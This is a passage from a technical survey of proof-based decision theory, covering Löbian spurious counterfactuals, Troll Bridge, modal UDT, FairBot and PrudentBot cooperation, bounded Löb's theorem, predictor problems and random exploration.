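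A therefore works out what would happen if it took a by considering models where it "provably" does not take a. This is usually harmless. In the original five-and-ten problem, for example, U returns 10 in every model where A takes the $10. It causes problems when the payoff depends on something that differs between these models and the standard one, such as which proofs exist.

### The altered five-and-ten problem

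In Fallenstein's version, action 2 always gives the middle outcome, say $5. Action 1 gives the best outcome, $10, unless PA refutes it, in which case it gives the worst, $0. With ◇A_1 as an abbreviation for ¬□¬A_1, the problem is:

- U_1 ↔ A_1 ∧ ◇A_1
- U_2 ↔ A_2
- U_3 ↔ A_1 ∧ □¬A_1

PA is sound, so if an agent takes action 1, PA does not prove that the agent doesn't. Every agent that takes action 1 therefore gets $10. For an agent that always takes action 1, A_1 is ⊤, and the condition for the best outcome reduces to ¬□⊥, the true statement that PA is consistent.

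Modal UDT, which looks for provable implications from the best outcome down, takes action 2 instead because PA proves A_1 → □¬A_1, which is equivalent to A_1 → U_3 by the definition of U_3. To see why PA proves this, reason in PA and suppose that PA proves A_1 → U_3 and the agent takes action 1.

1. PA proves A_2 → U_2 by definition, so the search stops at this implication at the latest.
2. The agent took action 1, so it must have stopped at A_1 → U_1 or A_1 → U_2. PA proves one of these.
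3. PA also proves A_1 → U_3. Only one outcome can occur, so PA proves ¬A_1.
4. Hence A_1 and □¬A_1 are both true, which means that U_3 is true.

PA therefore proves □(A_1 → U_3) → (A_1 → U_3), and by Löb's theorem it proves A_1 → U_3. If the agent really took action 1, PA would prove that the agent doesn't, which is impossible because PA is sound. So the agent takes action 2 and gets $5.

The ranks give the same result. With action 1 tried first:

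| Rank | □¬A_1 | The agent takes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | action 1 | worst |
| 1 | false | action 2 | middle |
| 2 | false | action 2 | middle |
| 3 | false | action 2 | middle |

At rank 0 every box is true, so every question gets a "yes" and the agent takes the first action it tries, action 1. □¬A_1 is also true there, so action 1 gives the worst outcome. The agent never takes action 1 at a higher rank, so all its information about action 1 comes from models in which PA is "inconsistent".

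Trying action 2 first doesn't help. The agent then takes action 1 only at rank 1, and again gets the worst outcome because it did not take action 1 at rank 0. Any agent gets the worst outcome at the lowest rank where it takes action 1, since ¬A_1 is true at every lower rank. Therefore, for any agent, PA can prove A_1 → U_1 only if PA refutes A_1.

A stronger theory helps with one of the two search orders. PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent, excludes rank 0. If modal UDT uses PA+1 and tries action 1 first, it takes action 1 at every rank and gets $10. If it tries action 2 first, no PA+n is strong enough. The agent takes action 2 at every rank up to n, takes action 1 and gets the worst outcome at rank n + 1, and takes action 2 at every later rank. Fallenstein also notes that one can define an analogous problem for each stronger theory, which defeats the first search order as well.

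### Why the agent has no warning

One defense of modal UDT is that its optimality theorem never covered this problem. The theorem applies to provably extensional problems, where GL proves that agents who take the same action get the same outcome. Fallenstein suspected that the altered problem is not provably extensional, and comparing two agents rank by rank confirms this. One agent takes action 1 at every rank, and the other takes it at every rank except 0. At rank 1 both take action 1, but the first gets the best outcome and the second gets the worst. One more failure also might not seem to matter, since every modal decision theory already fails on its own evil problem.

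The defence is weaker than it looks, because in reality the outcome does depend only on the action. Anyone who takes action 1 gets $10, though GL can't prove this.

Fallenstein's own answer concerns how to judge an agent. The optimality theorem compares the agent with others that might have been in its place, which Fallenstein calls a physical counterfactual. A logical counterfactual concerns what the same agent would have got if it had acted differently. Fallenstein defined a third-party version of the logical counterfactual for an observer who judges the agent by its own alternatives: action i *leads to* outcome j if PA proves A_i → U_j and does not prove ¬A_i.

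This definition sometimes gives no answer, which is useful. A program that always outputs Low provably does not output Med, so the definition gives no answer about Med, whereas modal UDT's search recommended Med. In the problem that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent, the PA-based agent that tries action 1 first chooses badly, but PA proves no outcome for action 1, so the observer knows not to expect a good choice. By this definition, an agent that faces its own evil problem has no better choice available.

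When every action leads to some outcome in this sense, PA refutes no action, so modal UDT takes an action that leads to the best of these outcomes.

The altered five-and-ten problem meets this condition. PA proves A_1 → U_3 and A_2 → U_2. It does not refute action 2, because the agent really takes it. It does not refute action 1 either, since A_1 → U_1 would then be provable and the agent would take action 1. By Fallenstein's definition, action 1 leads to $0, action 2 leads to $5, and the agent chose optimally. This result is complete and unambiguous, so it gives an observer no warning of the error. The definition has the same flaw as the agent's reasoning, because both evaluate action 1 only in the models where the agent takes it.

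In a discussion of the definition, a commenter suggested also allowing proofs from true extra axioms, and Fallenstein replied that the consistency axioms of PA+n would be enough. This gives the right answer in a world that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent, because PA+1 proves that action 1 leads to the best outcome. But in the altered five-and-ten problem, PA+1 and every stronger PA+n refute action 1 for the PA-based agent that tries it first. Only PA gives an informative result about action 1, and that result is still wrong by ordinary standards.

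### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a related example, described in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, in which the world does not refer to the agent's action inside □. Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents it as a story. An agent can cross a bridge or take a worse route through the stream. A troll under the bridge will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", which in the first version means that PA is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up −10, and not crossing 0.

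Let C mean "the agent crosses", and suppose the agent crosses if and only if PA proves C → U = 10. The following argument works inside PA. Suppose PA proves C → U = −10 and the agent crosses. Because the agent crosses, PA also proves C → U = 10, and it proves C by retracing the agent's search. PA is therefore inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and U = −10.

So if PA proves C → U = −10, then C → U = −10 is true. PA proves this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it also proves C → U = −10. (Demski's wording applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses. A commenter rightly objected that this is not valid in general, but applying the theorem to the whole implication, as here, avoids the problem.) The agent crosses only at rank 0, where the bridge blows up. In reality it doesn't cross, although the bridge would have held.

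Unlike Fallenstein's problem, Troll Bridge is provably extensional, so the optimality theorem applies. Modal UDT using PA+1 crosses, but would not if the troll checked the consistency of PA+1 instead. Modal UDT using PA also crosses if its search considers not crossing first. In that case, it stays off the bridge at rank 0, so PA proves that if the agent crosses, PA is consistent. The agent therefore crosses and gets 10.

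A commenter named Stuart similarly objected that the argument depends on what the agent does when its search fails. Demski replied that it is already worrying if an agent's good sense depends on its default action, and that one can change the troll to suit the agent, for instance to punish crossing by default. Fallenstein's problem defeats a PA-based agent with either search order without such an adjustment, because the payoff already depends on whether PA refutes the action.

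*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* records that both examples count against Garrabrant's conjecture that short proofs identify what would really happen. That post proposed a revised conjecture, which Eisenstat also refuted. Eisenstat's original post used a comparison with causal diagrams to explain what is wrong with the backward step from the action to the proof search. To predict the effect of setting a variable in such a diagram, one cuts the links from its causes and lets the change spread only to its effects. Eisenstat knew of no good counterpart to this for logical facts.

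### Is it a mistake not to cross?

The proof-based agent is certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, as if crossing could make PA inconsistent. This certainty looks wrong to Demski, who does not object to the agent's decision itself. The agent acts only on proof, and it cannot prove that PA is consistent, so it has no proof that the bridge is safe.

A commenter, Gurkenglas, thought this reasoning was sane: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I have proved that I am consistent, which means I am inconsistent and the bridge blows up. Demski answered with a chess example to show that one has to work out what a move leads to before deciding that it is foolish. In the example, a player can force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger. It would be absurd to reject the move on the grounds that only poor players put their queen in danger and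 a poor player would bungle the checkmate.

Gurkenglas replied that a player who has evidence for the checkmate but no proof might reasonably rely on the rule about queens. Demski conceded this, and agreed that a foolish-looking move can be a good reason to expect more foolish moves. The mistake would be to argue in a circle, where the move looks foolish only because one expects to make mistakes after it. Demski could even imagine deciding that the proof-based agent does not make this mistake.

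A probabilistic version strengthens the case against the agent. This agent gives probability 0 to anything PA refutes. If crossing has probability 0, it crosses, which is a version of the diagonal step. If not crossing has probability 0, it doesn't cross. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and doesn't cross if the two are tied. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because crossing had probability 0.

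Suppose PA proves C → U = −10 and the agent crosses. The expected utility of crossing can't have been higher than that of not crossing, so crossing must have had probability 0, and the troll blows up the bridge. By Löb's theorem again, PA proves C → U = −10, so the agent doesn't cross.

This agent does not need proof that the bridge is safe, so it could have taken a calculated risk. But it would not cross even if it lost only 0.000001 in an explosion and gained 10 by crossing safely. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) also stresses that the agent refuses whatever its prior beliefs. Demski thinks the reasoning is plainly wrong in this case.

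Random exploration, where an agent sometimes crosses by chance to learn what happens, doesn't solve the problem, because the troll can treat exploration as another dumb reason. Demski also reports, without proof, that an agent based on logical induction (a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences) may cross safely many times and then stop once it finds the Löbian proof. By contrast, an agent that learns by trial and error without logical reasoning keeps crossing if it starts out confident enough.

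Demski compares the agent to one that follows evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about the world. In a standard example, a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent may refuse to smoke because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Similarly, the agent at the bridge avoids crossing because crossing would be evidence of inconsistency. Another commenter argued that an observer who sees the agent start to cross should expect an explosion, but that the agent should not use this inference when deciding whether to cross.

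In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski proposes letting an agent's expectations about an action differ from what it can prove about that action. The Löbian argument then fails at the step from "the agent proves that crossing is bad" to "the agent does not cross". In the comments on *Troll Bridge*, Demski explains that such expectations should come from experience, such as crossing similar bridges safely. A critic worried about an agent that disregards a proof that its expectations are wrong. Demski accepted that crossing requires this, since an agent whose expectations always follow its proofs accepts the Löbian argument and does not cross.

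Simply removing the diagonal step would bring back the spurious proofs it was meant to prevent, which Demski considers much more common.

### Two agents that check their actions in different orders

In 2013, the LessWrong user Karl noticed that models in which PA is "inconsistent" can affect Slepnev's agent. Karl's example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which defecting against a cooperator yields 5 and cooperating with a defector yields 0. In its diagonal step, agent A first checks whether PA refutes defection, while A′ first checks cooperation. Two copies of either agent cooperate with each other, but when A plays A′, A gives up.

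In a model where PA is "inconsistent", each agent takes the first action it checks, so A defects and gets 5, while A′ cooperates and gets 0. Everything PA proves is true in this model, so 5 is the only payoff it could prove for A's defection, and 0 the only one for A′'s cooperation. If PA did prove that defecting gives A 5, A would either defect or give up because it had no value for cooperating. A could defect only if A′ really cooperated, since the proven payoff would have to be correct. But A′ would not choose to cooperate for a proven payoff of 0, because defecting always gives a higher payoff, so A gives up.

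Slepnev replied that the original proof was meant to cover only identical agents, and asked whether an agent should cooperate with a slightly modified copy of itself without proof that the copy will cooperate too. Slepnev thought UDT was essentially a theory for a single player, and that games between different agents probably needed a major new idea.

Another commenter suggested dropping the diagonal step and using a more powerful oracle to find the highest u for which PA proves A() = a → U() ≥ u for some action a. The agent would return an error if there was no highest u. Karl showed that this fails too. If PA proves that the agent returns an error, then PA refutes A() = a for every action a and so proves arbitrarily high bounds, which means there is no highest u and the agent does return an error. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the agent returns an error.

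The commenter then proposed keeping the diagonal step but having the agent go through PA's theorems in order and take the first action it finds refuted, so the order of the actions would no longer matter. Karl replied that this would work in the Prisoner's Dilemma if PA could prove that both agents' searches find the same action first. Otherwise there would still be a model of PA in which the two agents act differently, and the original difficulty would return.

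## Does hiding an action from oneself also hide it from others?

In Karl's example, A and A′ each keep their own actions unprovable in PA. PA then proves too little about how A′ will respond, so A gives up. A diagonal step therefore affects anyone who reasons in the same theory, including opponents. *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) treats the step as a defence against predictors in general, including the agent's own theory.

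### Contradicting a predictor

The halting problem is the model case. Suppose a program H reports whether any given program halts. Let P be a program that runs H on P's own code, then loops forever if H reports that P halts, and halts if H reports that P runs forever. Either report is false, so no program can correctly report, for every program, whether it halts.

A predictor might instead answer only some questions, but always correctly. P prevents such a predictor from answering, because any answer about P would be wrong. P then waits forever for H's report, much as e waits forever for a proof. An agent has to act, so it must either limit how long it waits or ask an oracle whether an answer will ever come.

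Nesov points out that an agent can hide its action from a predictor only if it can simulate that predictor in enough detail. The agent has to know how the predictor works and have enough computing power to find out what the predictor would conclude.

### The finite diagonal step

Without an oracle, A is an ordinary program that halts, so T proves which action it takes. A can still choose well if it doesn't find that proof before it acts, and Nesov gives a finite diagonal step that ensures this.

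Suppose A goes through T's proofs in order of length. In Newcomb's problem, the proofs of the two proper implications use only the code of U. Let N be the number of steps A takes to check all proofs up to the length of the longer one. A has found both implications by then, so it needs protection only for those N steps. Before doing anything else, A runs the search for N steps, and if it finds a proof of A() ≠ a for some action a, it takes a.

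Nesov assumes that T is sound, but consistency is enough here. If A took a because it had found a proof in T that A() ≠ a, T could also prove A() = a, since A's run is finite, and T would be inconsistent. The oracle version needs more than consistency because T may be unable to verify the oracle's "no".

However, N steps may not be enough to exclude spurious implications. Suppose A finds a proof of A() = 1 → U() = 0 of length at most L. Combining it with the proof of the proper implication gives a proof of A() ≠ 1, but this proof is slightly longer than 2L, so it might not be found within N steps. Nesov therefore extends the check to M steps, enough to cover proofs of that length. Any spurious implication that A could find in time would now also trigger the diagonal step, which cannot happen if T is consistent. So A finds only the proper values and takes only box 2. The extended check takes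 much more computation, because doubling the length of the proofs roughly squares the number of candidates to check.

The designer has to know L to choose M. A commenter, endoself, objected that M is part of A's code, so raising M may lengthen the proofs about A and change L. Nesov agreed that this could happen and replied that L must be an upper bound that still holds after M is in place.

In the Newcomb example it holds, because the two proofs never use A's code. But if the predictor runs A2, a different program with the same output, the agent also needs a proof that A2() = A(). If that proof only mentions M, raising M adds few symbols to it. But if the proof has to retrace A's run through the whole diagonal step, it is longer than any proof the step checks, and no choice of M will work.

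### Predictable to an opponent

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players benefit from some predictability. The diagonal step prevents a proof of "I cooperate", but Nesov notes that "if I cooperate, so does the other" can remain provable. For example, PA proves that Nisan's players act alike without proving what either does. The conditional is enough for them to compare cooperating with defecting.

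Some opponents require more. FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues study, cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a defector. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other, but Löb's theorem makes both cooperate. Let F_1 and F_2 mean that the first and second FairBot cooperate:

1. From their code, PA proves □F_2 → F_1 and □F_1 → F_2.
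2. A proof of F_1 ∧ F_2 yields a proof of each half, so PA proves □(F_1 ∧ F_2) → (□F_1 ∧ □F_2).
3. PA therefore proves □(F_1 ∧ F_2) → (F_1 ∧ F_2).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves F_1 ∧ F_2.

Earlier programs for this game cooperated only with exact copies of themselves, so two versions in different programming languages would defect against each other. FairBots don't compare code, and they can cooperate even when they use incompatible theories. For example, one that searches for proofs in PA + ¬Con(PA) cooperates with one that uses PA+1, because both theories include everything PA proves.

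FairBot has no diagonal step, and its cooperation depends on being provable. Against modal UDT, which keeps its action unprovable in many problems, it does much worse. Take the payoffs from Soares and Fallenstein's Prisoner's Dilemma, and suppose modal UDT uses PA, tries cooperation first and defects by default:

| Rank | Modal UDT | FairBot | Modal UDT's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperates | cooperates | 2 |
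| 1 | defects | cooperates | 3 |
| 2 | defects | defects | 1 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0 |
| 4 | defects | defects | 1 |

Nothing changes after rank 4, so modal UDT and FairBot both actually defect. If PA proved that modal UDT cooperates, it would also prove "if I defect, I get 3", and modal UDT would defect. So FairBot never finds a proof that modal UDT cooperates. A program that always cooperates would get 2 from FairBot. If modal UDT tries defection first, PA proves only the implication "if I cooperate, I get 0", so modal UDT cooperates and gets 0.

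An agent can use the conditional without hiding its cooperation. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes an agent that cooperates if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". This is a bounded form of cousin_it's agent A ↔ □(A → O), where O now means that the opponent cooperates. It contains half a diagonal step, because it cooperates if its theory proves that it does not (which makes the conditional provable too), but does not defect if its theory proves that it cooperates. With a large enough limit on proof length, it cooperates with copies of itself and with a bounded FairBot.

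Both agents also cooperate with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although defecting would give them a higher payoff. Barasz and colleagues therefore define PrudentBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that its opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot.

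The test against DefectBot needs the stronger theory. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates, which happens only if PA is inconsistent. So PA cannot prove that FairBot defects here, but PA+1 can. The defection is unprovable in PA because it results from a search that never succeeds, not because FairBot hides it.

All these programs except the bounded ones are *modal agents*. A modal agent's action is equivalent to a formula about how its opponent acts towards it and towards simpler modal agents, with every such action inside a □. PrudentBot's reference to a third party is necessary. Suppose a modal agent's action depends only on how its opponent acts towards it, and PA proves that it cooperates with FairBot. PA then also proves that FairBot cooperates with it, so inside a □ there is no difference between FairBot and CooperateBot, and the agent cooperates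 with both.

### Cooperation with bounded searches

Like Nisan's formula, the unbounded FairBot is not a program anyone could run. FairBot_k is a bounded version that looks only for proofs of at most k characters. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves that two copies of FairBot_k cooperate if k is large enough, although one might expect them to reach the limit and defect because each seems to need the other to move first.

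Write □_k φ for "φ has a proof of at most k characters". The proof system has to be able to describe computations, write the number k in about log k characters, and use abbreviations. Let e be a computable function such that if φ has a proof of at most k characters, the system can prove □_k φ in at most e(k) characters. Let p(k) be a formula with one free variable, and let f be a computable function that grows faster than e(c·log k) for every constant c. The theorem is:

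If the system proves that □_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k) for every k, then there is a number k̂ such that it proves p(k) for every k > k̂.

Critch expects e to grow only linearly in practical systems. In that case, f just has to grow faster than log k.

The proof follows Löb's, but also keeps track of proof lengths. It uses a function g that grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that e(g(k)) grows more slowly than f(k).

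1. A version of the diagonal lemma gives a formula ψ(k) equivalent to □_{g(k)} ψ(k) → p(k).
2. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. The system can prove this fact in at most e(g(k)) characters. Putting the two proofs together gives a proof of p(k), which for large k has fewer than f(k) characters.
3. By the theorem's assumption, p(k) is then true. So □_{g(k)} ψ(k) implies p(k), which is what ψ(k) states.
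4. The argument so far is a single proof that covers all large k. Applying it to a particular k adds only about log k characters, so ψ(k) has a proof shorter than g(k). By step 3, p(k) follows.

For two copies of FairBot_k, let p(k) be "FairBot_k cooperates with its copy" and let f(k) = k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, FairBot_k finds it and cooperates, so the assumption holds. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and none gave the right answer with a valid argument.

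Two copies of a program like FairBot both take the action that requires a proof. Critch and colleagues also consider a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. It seems more generous than FairBot, but by the same theorem two copies of it defect when k is large.

Critch extends the cooperation result to agents with different code. Each agent must cooperate if it finds a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) characters that its opponent cooperates, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's code. Any two such agents cooperate when their values of k are large enough, provided that G(ℓ) is always greater than 6f(2^ℓ) for some function f(k) that grows more slowly than k but faster than e(c·log k) for every c. If e is linear, G needs to grow only slightly faster than ℓ.

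### When the agent can simulate the predictor

A predictor may have much less computing power than the agent it predicts. Gary Drescher raised a version of Newcomb's problem, called "agent simulates predictor", in which the agent can work out what the predictor will do by running it. Whatever the result, taking both boxes then seems to add $1,000. The predictor cannot run the agent, but it can follow this reasoning, so it leaves box 2 empty.

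*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* formalises two versions, and the agent does well in one of them. The agent searches from the highest payoff down, as modal UDT does. The predictor fills box 2 if it proves that the agent takes only that box.

In the successful version, the agent searches ZFC's proofs up to some large length, while the predictor searches all of PA's proofs. ZFC proves that PA is sound, so it proves that the prediction can't be wrong. It also proves that the agent halts, and hence that PA can prove what the agent does. ZFC therefore has a short proof that the agent takes only box 2 if and only if PA proves that it does. The agent finds no proof that it can get $1,001,000, then finds one that taking only box 2 pays $1,000,000, so it takes only box 2. PA proves this, so the predictor fills the box. The agent's failed search for $1,001,000 works as a finite diagonal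 step, which hides the action only from short ZFC proofs. The predictor can still find the action because it searches longer proofs too.

With the two searches exchanged, the predictor has the length limit and uses ZFC, while the agent uses all of PA's proofs. PA can prove each step of the predictor's run, and therefore whether box 2 is full. If it is full, PA proves that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000. If it is empty, the best payoff PA can prove is $1,000, also for taking both. The agent takes both boxes either way. ZFC has a short proof of this, so the predictor leaves box 2 empty and the agent gets $1,000.

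A comment on the post points out that the agent's theory does not prove the predictor's theory consistent, so taking both boxes is arguably right. The commenter still finds it worrying that PA proves that taking only box 2 would pay nothing, and does not prove that it would pay $1,000,000. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* obtains the same success and failure with oracles instead of length limits, so the failure does not depend on the predictor running out of time.

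### Making the prediction unprovable

Nesov proposes applying the diagonal step to the predictor's prediction. Suppose the predictor looks for a proof that the agent takes only box 2, and predicts that it takes both if it finds none. If the predictor's theory is sound, a prediction of one box is always correct. The agent takes both boxes if it proves, within M steps of its own search, that the predictor has predicted one box. Finding such a proof would make a correct prediction wrong, so the agent can't find one. It may still be able to prove that if it takes only box 2, the predictor will have predicted one box.

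Slepnev asked whether the predictor would simply predict two boxes, and Wei Dai made the difficulty more precise. If the predictor predicts one box, a record of its run proves this, and the proof's length is proportional to the running time. An agent that checks all proofs up to a sufficient length must find this proof. The diagonal step could prevent this only by changing the prediction.

Nesov replied that the agent does not search for that long, because M is very small compared with what the agent could do and the agent acts as soon as it finds the conditional. Its run is therefore also short enough for the weak predictor to analyse. This answers Wei Dai's objection if the conditional has a proof much shorter than the record of the predictor's run. Nesov did not show that it does, and left open the problem of formalising the proposal and proving that the agent takes one box and the predictor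 predicts it. The proposal also requires a powerful agent to stop thinking at the right moment, but gives no general rule for finding that moment.

Wei Dai also asked how an agent would know which parts of the world are opponents whose actions it should make unpredictable. Nesov suggested that the agent might not need to know. Perhaps it should try to make every fact unprovable on its own but provable given the agent's action, which might be what it means to control a fact. If so, the agent would want this for as many facts as possible, including its opponents' decisions.

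### Which predictors cannot prove the action

With an oracle and a Σ1-sound T, the diagonal step defeats any predictor that relies on proofs in T, no matter how long it searches. The finite step defeats only searches that stop early enough. Neither prevents a predictor from guessing correctly without a proof.

A predictor with a stronger theory may still be able to prove the action. In the version of Drescher's problem that ends badly, the agent's search for the unreachable $1,001,000 ensures that PA cannot prove which action the agent takes, but the predictor proves it in ZFC. A theory much weaker than ZFC is often enough. For example, PA + Con(PA) proves the action in the simplest modal decision problem when modal UDT tries the worse action first.

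No single consistency axiom is enough for every problem, as the title of *PA 100 cannot always predict modal UDT* indicates. Suppose the better of two outcomes occurs exactly if □^100⊥ is true, whatever the agent does. Modal UDT using PA, with action 1 tried first, takes action 1 at every rank up to 100. At rank 101, it takes action 2, because "if I take action 2, I get the better outcome" is provable when the agent has not taken action 2 at any lower rank. It also takes action 2 at all later ranks. PA+100 allows rank 100, so it cannot prove which action the agent takes, but PA+101 proves that the agent takes action 2.

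## Must an agent be ignorant of its own action in order to choose well?

The argument for keeping an agent ignorant of its own action is that if a theory T refutes an action, T proves every statement of the form "if the agent takes this action, then X". T must therefore not refute any action the agent still wants to compare. Benson-Tilsen's search-order corollary supports this for one class of agents, but even for these agents, PA may harmlessly prove that the agent takes the better bill.

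Jessica Taylor's *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* describes counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. On this view, an agent has a choice only in the sense that it doesn't yet know which action it will take. Once it finds out, its if-then statements about the other actions become vacuous. Taylor once held this view but moved away from it, partly because it makes one agent's choice hard for another to judge. An observer who has already computed the action can prove anything about the alternatives.

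A commenter on *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018) suggested that an agent that knows its action need not consider alternatives, since it could inspect its own algorithm, see that it takes the $10, and stop there. Nesov replied that the inspection might show it taking the $5. If the agent stops there, it takes the $5 and so confirms the result. If it responds by taking the $10, it contradicts the result, so a correct inspection could never have produced it.

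### Dividing by zero

An agent that uses probabilities has the same difficulty. It usually evaluates an action a by averaging the possible utilities, weighted by the conditional probabilities

P(U = u | A = a) = P(U = u and A = a) / P(A = a).

If the agent is certain that it will not take a, both probabilities on the right are 0 and the ratio is undefined. For example, an agent that is certain it will take the $5 cannot calculate what taking the $10 is worth.

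This certainty is hard to avoid in standard probability theory, which assigns probability 1 to every logical truth. An agent that knows its deterministic code and its inputs therefore gives probability 1 to the action it actually takes and 0 to every other action. General doubt about the situation doesn't help much. *Embedded Agency* points out that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still have the same trouble when it reasons about that 95% case.

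The probabilistic version of the diagonal step makes the agent take any action with probability 0, but it does not apply to an action with positive probability, however small. This matters if the agent assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Self-reference may prevent it from knowing its own probabilities exactly, even if it can know them to within any chosen margin. It can then be certain that the probability of an action a is below 1/2, below 1/3, below 1/4 and so on, but not 0. No ordinary number fits this description, but a non-standard model contains infinitesimal numbers that do. The diagonal step may therefore guarantee a only an infinitesimal probability.

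Dividing by an infinitesimal is possible, but the result describes the world in the rare case where the agent takes a, including whatever caused it to do so. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, regard this as the deeper problem. Conditional probabilities can be well defined and still reflect what could cause an action as well as what the action would cause. For example, if an agent goes right only when a cosmic ray has damaged it, its probabilities conditional on going right describe a world in which it is damaged.

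More ignorance is not always better, either. Evidential decision theory, which evaluates actions by these conditional probabilities, can recommend an action merely because taking it would be good news. Ellery Eells argued that enough self-knowledge prevents this in most cases. Soares and Fallenstein give a case where they think his defence fails. A trading agent sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether there is a scandal, and who can perfectly predict the agent, sends it a message exactly when either there is no scandal and the agent will pay $100 million on reading the message, or there is a scandal and the agent won't pay. Once the message arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so the evidential agent pays. The payment has no effect on whether there is a scandal, and the agent's willingness to pay lets the researcher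 collect $100 million whenever there isn't one.

### What random exploration repairs and distorts

An agent can give every action a nonzero probability by occasionally acting at random, which researchers call epsilon-exploration. Every conditional probability is then defined. If the agent faces similar choices often enough, it also learns what each action leads to, and taking the $10 once corrects any false belief that it is worth nothing.

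Exploration works only if the agent cannot predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing from it about ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest keeping exploration unpredictable by having the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure which one it will take. This is the same diagonal step as before, with a confidence threshold in place of a proof.

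Exploration can also mislead an agent, because acting unpredictably can have different results from acting the same way as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read its source code. Stealing as a rare random experiment may be profitable, since the interviewer may not foresee it or may not think a one-off anomaly worth punishing, but a policy of stealing would keep the applicant from getting the job. An agent that learned about stealing only from its experiments would therefore overestimate its value.

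Some experiments are also irreversible. An agent that keeps exploring will sooner or later shut itself off if it has that option. Garrabrant mentions a way around this for an agent that can simulate worlds in which its random numbers came out differently. With high probability the agent never explores, and it learns from the simulated worlds where it does. But the results are reliable only if the environment doesn't also learn from those worlds, and an environment that contains other agents may well do so.

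Gurkenglas proposed exploring with an infinitesimal probability ε, so that exploration never happens. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent chooses a probability p of taking the $10 and looks for a proof that its expected utility is some linear function of p. Suppose it finds a proof of the spurious function 5 − 5p. It then sets p to its minimum, ε, and expects 5 − 5ε. But its real expected utility is 5 + 5ε, so the spurious function is false and Löb's theorem can't make it true.

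Garrabrant replied with a two-agent version. You and a twin with the same code each face the two bills, and you both get nothing if you choose differently. You can prove that your twin does what you do, which gives the function 5 + 5p. If Löb's theorem also yields a proof that your twin takes the $5, you get 5 − 5p as well. These functions are incompatible, so you need a default. If the default is the $5, both of you take it, as the Löbian argument required. Gurkenglas objected that the twins' random bits might differ, so neither can prove that they always act alike. For Garrabrant, the example shows that the proposal depends on a separation between agent and environment. Someone has to specify which random events belong to the agent alone, and that specification already supplies a causal counterfactual.

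One repair would be for the agent to take an action that exposes the contradiction between the two functions. Garrabrant considers this so similar to the diagonal step that it makes the rest of the proposal unnecessary. He also warns that the diagonal step was designed for agents that know all the consequences of what they prove. A more haphazard reasoner might never prove "I take the $5" but still prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2". That proof would complete the Löbian argument without triggering the diagonal step.

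### Comparing actions with a causal model

Causal decision theory does not divide by the probability of an action. In the formulation that Gallow, in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, uses, the agent has a credence C(w) in each possible world w, a desirability D(w) for each world, and a function would_a for each action a. Given a world w, this function returns the probability that each world v would result if the agent took a in w. The utility of a is

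U(a) = Σ_w C(w) · Σ_v would_a(w)(v) · D(v).

The five-and-ten problem has two worlds, w5 and w10, named after the bill the agent takes. In w5, taking the $10 bill would result in w10. An agent that is certain of w5 therefore still calculates a value of 10 for taking the $10 bill and 5 for taking the $5 bill. It can know its action and still see that another would be better, which gives it a reason to change its mind.

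The agent needs the function would_a before it can do this, and a description of the world as a program doesn't include it. The function usually comes from a causal diagram with a single node for the agent's action. Soares and Fallenstein object that an accurate description of a machine contains transistors but no such node. It is also hard to draw a boundary around an agent that runs on several computers. Even where the boundary is clear, treating the action as a single node may leave out effects that matter, such as the computation overheating the machine.

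A causal model also treats too little as depending on the agent's choice if a copy of the agent exists elsewhere. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents, changing one agent's node doesn't change the other's action. If the other cooperates with probability p, cooperating gives 2p and defecting gives 2p + 1, so each agent defects and gets 1, when mutual cooperation would have given each 2. Many causal decision theorists accept this result. Functional decision theory, a generalisation of UDT, changes the output of the agent's algorithm wherever the algorithm occurs, rather than at a single node.

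To do that, one has to recognise the same algorithm in a different programming language or in deliberately obscured code. Soares and Fallenstein add the case of an opponent who matches the agent's action 80% of the time and otherwise does the opposite. *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that a full specification of functional decision theory needs a notion of similarity between algorithms. It also needs an account of what follows from a logical impossibility, since a fixed algorithm can return only what it does return. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossibles, and Kocurek notes in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that the theory's proponents admit they have no satisfactory account of them.

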